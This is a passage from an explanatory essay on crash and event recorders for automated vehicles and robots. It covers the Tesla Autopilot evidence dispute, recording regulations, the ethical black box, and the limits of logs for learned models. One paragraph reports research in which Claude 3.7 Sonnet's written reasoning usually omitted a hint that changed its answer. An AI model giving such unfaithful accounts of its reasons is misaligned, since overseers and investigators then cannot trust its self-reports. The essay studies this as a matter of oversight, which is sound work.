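In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disagreed about whether the record still existed. In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone. His car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

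The car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" about three minutes after the crash, according to Electrek (2025), which read the trial transcripts. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that Tesla's cars then routinely marked the local copy for deletion. When the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it could not be found. The lawyers turned to the hacker greentheonly, who found it within minutes on a copy of the Autopilot computer's data. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025). The snapshot showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including the woman who died, according to The Spokesman-Review.

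Electrek calls Tesla's handling of the data a cover-up, while Newser reports that Tesla described it as clumsy but not malicious. The recovered files prove that Tesla received the snapshot, but they can't show whether anyone at the company decided to hide it.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* puts the damages at $42.6 million in compensation plus another $200 million. How much the missing data influenced the jury is unclear. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions that data was deleted when it discusses the punitive damages. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman and another specialist in vehicle data point instead to Autopilot's use on roads it was not designed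 for, weak monitoring of drivers and Tesla's marketing. The trial judge upheld the verdict. Tesla's appeal was still under way in November 2026, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported the company's argument that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

The snapshot could not have settled that argument, because people can accept that the cameras detected a person, the driver wasn't looking and the car didn't stop, and still disagree about how to divide the blame. Both sides should have been able to start from those facts, but they needed a hacker's help to do so. If the car had also stored a code for the snapshot with an outside party, Tesla would at least have known from the start that it had a snapshot to find.

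### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most recording rules for cars deal with the crash itself, and few cover the decisions that led to it.

| Rule | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on event data recorders | A common format for speed, braking and similar data from the last 5 seconds before a crash | Carmakers do not have to fit a recorder |
| EU vehicle safety rules | A similar recorder in every new car since July 2024 | Little about what an automated system perceived or decided |
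| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | A record of who or what was driving | Nothing about why the system acted |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Does not apply yet |

The US regulator decided in December 2024 to lengthen the recording to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, but gave carmakers until at least September 2027 to comply. A 20-second recording would cover the whole of the invented handover. A five-second recording would include the operator's acceptance, 4.6 seconds before the crash, but miss the bus's request for help, 7.5 seconds before the crash.

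Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a record of a handover. The car must log when its system switches on or off, when it issues a takeover request, when the driver overrides it and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. The times need only be accurate to within a second, but the log must preserve the order of events. If the clocks on a bus and a console could each be off by a second, the 2.6-second gap in the invented log could have been anything from 0.6 to 4.6 seconds.

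Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the systems. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must include the name of whoever checked the result, so there is no such list for a system that helps to run an electricity grid. Six months is also rather short. The relief valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open in an earlier incident, a year before the accident, and a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the record of that incident before the accident happened.

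These duties start on the same postponed dates as Article 14, in December 2027 and August 2028. They mostly do not apply to cars, trains and aircraft, which sector-specific laws cover instead.

### A black box for robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". They chose the name because they think it irresponsible to use a robot among people without one. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard.

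The draft has fields for much of what the invented log contains. Each record of the robot's activity carries the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's. The recorder can store a motor's commanded and actual positions, along with a code for each decision and the reason for it. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives recording periods of 17 to 25 hours for a flight data recorder and as little as 30 seconds for one in a car.

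The draft's main weakness is that nearly all the useful fields, including sensor readings, motor positions and decisions, are optional. A robot could comply while recording little more than the time. The check on each record also uses a non-cryptographic hash, which catches accidental damage but would not stop a competent forger. Winfield and colleagues published the draft to invite comments, and both problems would be easy to fix.

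In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident with a powered frame worn on the upper body. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the victim and witnesses and comparing their accounts with the log. Using both interviews and the log is sensible, because a motor's position cannot show what the wearer thought the machine was about to do.

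### What it did, and why

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected such a recorder to let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is reasonable for a robot that reasons in explicit steps, because the log will contain the faulty step, but too optimistic for a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

The Uber car that crashed in Tempe used both hand-written rules and software that had learned from examples. The log showed that the system kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, and the NTSB found that each time it did so, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. That was a hand-written rule, so anybody could read it, see why the predictions were poor and change it. The classifications came from the learned software. The log could show that it had labelled her a vehicle, but nobody could find the reason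 by reading the code.

An investigator who has the camera images, the exact model and every number it calculated can rerun the model on suitable hardware and get the same answer. This establishes beyond doubt what the model did. But the calculation may consist of billions of multiplications, with no step that corresponds to reasoning such as "this is a bicycle, so she isn't a pedestrian". More data of the same kind won't help, because the record of the calculation is already complete.

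The investigator can learn more by experiment, for example by removing the bicycle from the image, brightening the street or moving the pedestrian onto a crossing, and running the model again after each change. If removing the bicycle corrects the label, the bicycle contributed to the error. Engineers can often fix the fault with this information, but it doesn't show how the model will treat a wheelchair or a pushchair.

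A model's own account of its reasons is less reliable. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A "reason" field filled in by a learned model therefore shows what the model wrote but may not show why it acted, and investigators should check it against other evidence.

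### Does a record prevent anything?

Sceptics can object that recorders do not protect anyone during an accident. A recorder did not slow the Jeju Air jet or free the pedestrian under the Cruise car. A company might also spend money on logging that it should have spent on brakes, then present the log as a safety feature.

As the objection says, a record cannot prevent the accident it documents. It can help prevent a later one, but only if somebody has to act on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors studied the incident and wrote memos warning that it could happen again with worse results. His colleagues did not pass the warning on to the plants in time.

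The same thing happened near Washington, where the data were far better. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided there, killing all 67 people on board. Afterwards, the NTSB searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), a review by the US National Academies concluded that the FAA and the Army had not done enough to identify and address these recurring risks. After the collision, the FAA restricted helicopters near the airport and stopped letting pilots and controllers rely on sight alone to keep helicopters and airliners apart near busy airports. It could have used the existing records to justify both steps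 earlier.

The duty to record therefore has to come with a duty to act. US law requires the transport secretary to answer an NTSB recommendation within 90 days, but the answer can be a refusal, as it was on backup power for the voice recorders in older aircraft.
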